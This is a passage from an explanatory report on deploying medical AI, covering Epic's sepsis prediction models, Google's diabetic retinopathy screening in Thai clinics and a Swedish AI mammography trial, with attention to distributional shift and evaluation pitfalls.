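In a letter co-written with Singh, Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts at Michigan spurious and blame distributional shift, arguing that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In the notation of the first section, this is a change in p(y|x), because a fever that once suggested a bacterial infection now often came from a virus.

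Wong and colleagues, again including Singh, were more cautious. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more likely to trigger an alert. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been for patients who really were in danger. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it cannot show whether a larger share of alerts was false.

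The counts show that cancelled operations were not the whole cause. Even if every patient no longer on the wards had been too healthy to trigger an alert, the hospitals would still have had 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients, or 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients with higher scores or from rising scores among existing patients.

The mix of patients, p(x), had clearly changed, but it is uncertain whether the meaning of a given score had changed too. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as those without it, despite a large difference in alerts. This is evidence against a collapse in AUC, but the scores could still have been too high for COVID-19 patients' risk of sepsis.

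The pause was reasonable under either explanation. Even accurate alerts burden an overstretched ward, and as Wong and colleagues point out, hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis. Michigan later turned the alerts back on and used version 1 until it adopted the next version in late 2024.

### Version 2 and local tuning

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on data from their own past patients.

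Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. For each system they found the score that gave 60% sensitivity:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
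| Sepsis prevalence | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. This range is good evidence of differences between sites, because version 1 has the same fixed weights at every hospital and the researchers used one definition of sepsis throughout.

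Even after tuning, hospitals needed different score thresholds to reach the same sensitivity. The threshold for 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected or miss far more cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts had a lower positive predictive value than those at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

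Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 works best on patients who arrive with sepsis or develop it soon afterwards. It had higher AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where most cases began in the emergency department, than at Michigan and Oregon, whose large specialist hospitals treat more complex cases.

Laboratory routines also affect the results. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but 10% at Emory. The model's 60% sensitivity at Michigan therefore corresponds to about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

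Version 2 performed much better than its predecessor when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, with AUCs still between 0.80 and 0.90. But the alerts were live during the study, and Sepsis-3 partly depends on whether staff order cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could have helped the patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert would then have counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced version 2, which suggests that this effect was small.

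### How the definition and the counting method change version 2's results

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and tested it on 198,494 later ones. They evaluated the same scores against three definitions of sepsis, choosing alert thresholds that balanced sensitivity and specificity.

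| Definition | Main use | Prevalence | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Changing the definition of sepsis moved the AUC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between the best and worst of the four health systems. A hospital that compares its AUC with a published one could easily mistake the effect of a different definition for a problem with its patients or equipment.

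The AUC also depends on which patients a study includes. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. For Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, because those with and without sepsis are harder to tell apart in that group. The 2021 Michigan test covered only hospitalized patients, so comparing its AUC of 0.63 with version 2's headline figures exaggerates the improvement.

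Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test using only scores from before treatment and concluded that performance did not fall significantly. That holds when the cutoff is blood cultures or antibiotics, but when the cutoff was the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

The model also scores each patient many times, which complicates evaluation. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned copy of version 2 on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. They first gave each patient a single score, as most studies do, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false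 alerts for every true one.

They then checked the scores hour by hour for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and averaged the results. The AUC dropped to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance because it ignores false alerts early in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. It also leaves little time for a false alarm in patients without sepsis, whose median stay was 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

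Other researchers have found a smaller drop. The four health systems had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when Wong and colleagues assessed individual predictions over 12 hours, and Mass General Brigham's was 0.84 over eight hours. Tuning could explain part of the difference, as could the averaging at Tufts. That method compares patients at the same point in their stay, so the model's AUC does not improve if its scores are higher in the first hours, when most sepsis occurs. The per-patient AUC of 0.86 suggests that version 2 can rank patients well without tuning, though nobody at Tufts ran a tuned copy for comparison.

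### How many hospitals check their models

According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1 of its sepsis model in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals to find out how many check such tools. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated them for accuracy (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*; MedTech Dive). Hospitals with more money and those that built their own models were more likely to have evaluated their models.

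Newer figures from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, are somewhat better. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive models had tested at least some of them for accuracy on their own data, and 71% had tested most or all. The share that had tested most or all was 76% among hospitals in a larger system but only 41% among independent ones. The survey did not cover which definition of the outcome hospitals used, or whether they excluded scores from after treatment began.

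## Google's diabetic eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had graded photographs of Thai patients very accurately before Google tried it in Thai clinics. In the clinics, the system sometimes gave no answer, and getting one could take staff a lot of work. Testing a model on a hospital's own patients shows how often its answers are right, but may not reveal either of these problems.

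### Eye screening before the system arrived

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak or become blocked, and fragile new ones grow in the most advanced stage. Fluid can also collect at the centre of the retina (diabetic macular edema). People with diabetes need regular eye photographs because they may notice nothing for years, and early treatment can prevent the worst outcomes.

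Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019). Most patients live at least 100 kilometres from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work. The national screening programme, set up in 2013, aimed to reach 60% of people with diabetes but screened fewer than half each year, partly because it lacked trained graders.

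In the clinics described in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), a nurse photographed the patient's eyes and was the first to look at the images. Most nurses felt able to tell whether there was disease, but not how severe it was. They emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and the results typically took another one to two weeks. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and got an answer within days, or occasionally hours. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports waits of up to 10 weeks.

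### What the system returns

Google's system, Automated Retinal Disease Assessment, was meant to give a result in less than 10 minutes. Its CE mark, the European clearance for medical devices, dated from 2018 and also covered Thailand.

The system runs a photograph of the retina through ten neural networks and combines their outputs. These outputs are numbers between 0 and 1 for each of five grades of retinopathy, for macular edema, and for whether the image is good enough to grade. The system then applies thresholds to the numbers to get a result. If the image quality is too low, it returns "ungradable" instead of a diagnosis.

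Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested it on archived photographs from 7,517 patients in all 13 of Thailand's health regions. This was an external validation, with photographs from several makes of camera. On 25,326 gradable images, the system had an AUC of 0.987 for retinopathy that was at least moderate, the level at which patients need a referral. The study compared it with the nurses, technicians and ophthalmologists who normally graded photographs for the programme:

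| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| System | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Regional graders | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| System, adjusted | 86.2% | 93.4% |
| Regional graders, adjusted | 61.1% | 95.9% |

The adjusted figures are probably closer to the truth, because the main analysis assumed that the system and the grader were right whenever they agreed. Retinal specialists had mainly judged images on which the two disagreed, but checks on a sample showed that sometimes both were wrong in the same way. Even after the adjustment, the system found far more of the disease than the graders did, so the results give little sign that a change of country or camera had made its grading worse.

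The study left out 4,595 of 29,943 images, or 15%, because the system, the grader or both rated them ungradable. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the system's performance.

### Fieldwork in eleven clinics

Over eight months, Beede's team regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. Nurses had expected the system to help them improve their own grading and to back them up when doctors dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one said. These hopes were partly met. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede reports that nurses could identify a positive result immediately and with confidence, which led to faster referrals.

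The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans, but nurses in the clinics often photographed dozens of patients an hour in rooms that were not dark enough. The camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which is widest in the dark. Many of the images were blurred or had dark areas that could hide signs of disease.

Slow internet connections also delayed screening because the system ran on remote servers. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. With one photograph of each eye, uploading took two to three minutes per patient, so a clinic uploading images one at a time could screen at most 20 to 30 patients an hour, even if the system accepted every photograph. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and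 that the clinic had screened only 10 in the first two hours.

A patient could run into several of the problems the nurses described in a single visit. She arrives early and waits while other patients' images upload. The nurse photographs her eyes in a room that is too bright, sees no sign of disease and sends the images to the system, which returns "ungradable" for one eye. The nurse retakes the picture or tries to edit it, but the system rejects it again. Under the study's original rules, the patient then has to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which may mean losing a day's pay and finding transport. Under the old routine, an ophthalmologist would have received the same photograph by email and might have been able to read it. The patient would have waited longer for the result but might not have needed to travel.

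After seeing such cases, the researchers changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's medical records and referred the patient only if necessary. The team also began holding workshops in which nurses and specialists at future sites designed their own routines around the system.

### Rejected images and wrong diagnoses

Beede and colleagues recorded unusable images and disrupted work in the Thai clinics, but their study provides no evidence about how often the system was wrong on the images it graded. Engadget's headline and its comparison with "90 percent accuracy in the lab" give the impression that the system's diagnoses got worse in Thailand, which the study did not measure.

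The poor photographs were still a case of distributional shift. The clinics' images were darker and blurrier than those in the training data, so p(x), in the notation of the first section, had changed. The quality check rejected such images, so some patients received no diagnosis when they might otherwise have received a wrong one. The slow connections and long journeys were not distributional shift, and training the model on blurrier photographs would not have fixed them.

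It might not have fixed all the rejections either. In the 2019 study, specialists reviewed about 1,000 images on which the system and the regional grader disagreed about whether they were good enough to grade for retinopathy. The specialists sided with the system 71% of the time. This suggests the system's standard was often reasonable, although the images came from an archive, not from the clinics Beede's team visited.

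A more lenient check risks giving results for photographs too poor to grade. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a different system, tested on 686 eyes at a health centre in Moga, India. Human graders judged 50 of the eyes ungradable from their photographs, including 21 with cataracts, which cloud the lens. The system rejected only four. Staff would have had few interruptions, but they would have received results for the other 46 eyes.

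An accuracy figure based only on gradable images leaves out the patients whose photographs the system rejects. Suppose a clinic screens 100 patients who have the disease. The system rejects the photographs of 20 patients and correctly flags 76 of the other 80. The published sensitivity would be 95%, the same as if the system had graded all 100 patients and flagged 95, but only 76 would have received a correct result.

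Referring all 200 rejected patients could find the other 20 cases, but it would also send 180 healthy people on the trip, five times as many as the system wrongly flagged. Many of those referred would not go. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) cites a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients attended their referral appointment when an AI-supported result was available immediately, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human grader.

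Studies of AI eye screening often leave out ungradable images when reporting results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review that found about 30 studies in low- and middle-income countries had done this.

### The prospective study

The accuracy figures that Beede's fieldwork could not supply came from nine primary care sites in the national programme. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues analysed 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its results during the visit, and US-certified retina specialists later supplied the reference diagnoses. For vision-threatening disease, meaning severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular edema, the results were:

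| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 94.7% | 91.4% | 95.4% | 79.2% |
| Thai retina specialists | 93.5% | 84.8% | 95.5% | 75.6% |

This is good evidence that the system's grading held up in working clinics. But the accuracy figures again leave out ungradable images, so they don't contradict what the nurses had reported. The study referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy and macular edema, so the 31.5% doesn't measure the rate of either disease or image rejection.

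The Thai specialists in the table were also there to protect patients. They read every image after the system did, so a patient it had wrongly cleared could still get a referral. At 91.4% sensitivity, the system would miss about nine in every 100 patients with vision-threatening disease, and a specialist could catch some of those. But every patient still needed some of a retina specialist's time, which is in short supply in Thailand.

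Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that the national programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so the results might not hold if those graders did the second reading. The 2019 test gives some reason for concern, since the regional graders missed more than a quarter of the moderate or worse disease. Yuan and Lee also considered it unproven that the system saved staff time or made patients more likely to attend their referrals, and warned that specialist care might not be available for the extra patients it found.

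### Screening since the study

Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*. The Thai partner is Perceptra. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that by March 2026 partners in India, Thailand and Australia had used the model for more than one million screenings, with results in as little as two minutes.

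Those numbers show that the programme overcame its early difficulties enough to spread. They don't include how many photographs the system now rejects or how many of the patients it refers get treatment.

### A mammography trial in Sweden

A randomised trial can capture more of these losses because it compares what happens to everyone in each group, including people for whom the technology works badly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women who had breast screening either with AI support or with the standard reading of each mammogram by two radiologists. The analysis excluded only 19 of them.

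The AI system sorted mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists spot possible cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Specificity was 98.5% in both, so the AI group's screening found more cancers without raising more false alarms. The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

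To calculate sensitivity, the researchers counted the cancers that screening had missed. They used interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it did.

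The AI system did well in the setting where Swedish radiologists were going to use it, but the trial tested only one system with one type of mammography machine in one country. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so those with less experience might not benefit as much. The researchers also had no data on race or ethnicity, as an expert notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, so they could not check whether the system worked equally well for different groups.

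A programme elsewhere would at least need to check the alert threshold on its own machines, because a threshold carried over badly between scanner makes in the breast-cancer study by Roschewitz and colleagues. Google did this with a different mammography system at 12 screening sites in London, where the results did not affect patients' care. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes how researchers watched for distributional shift and adjusted the thresholds during the study, based on the share of women the system would have called back for more tests.
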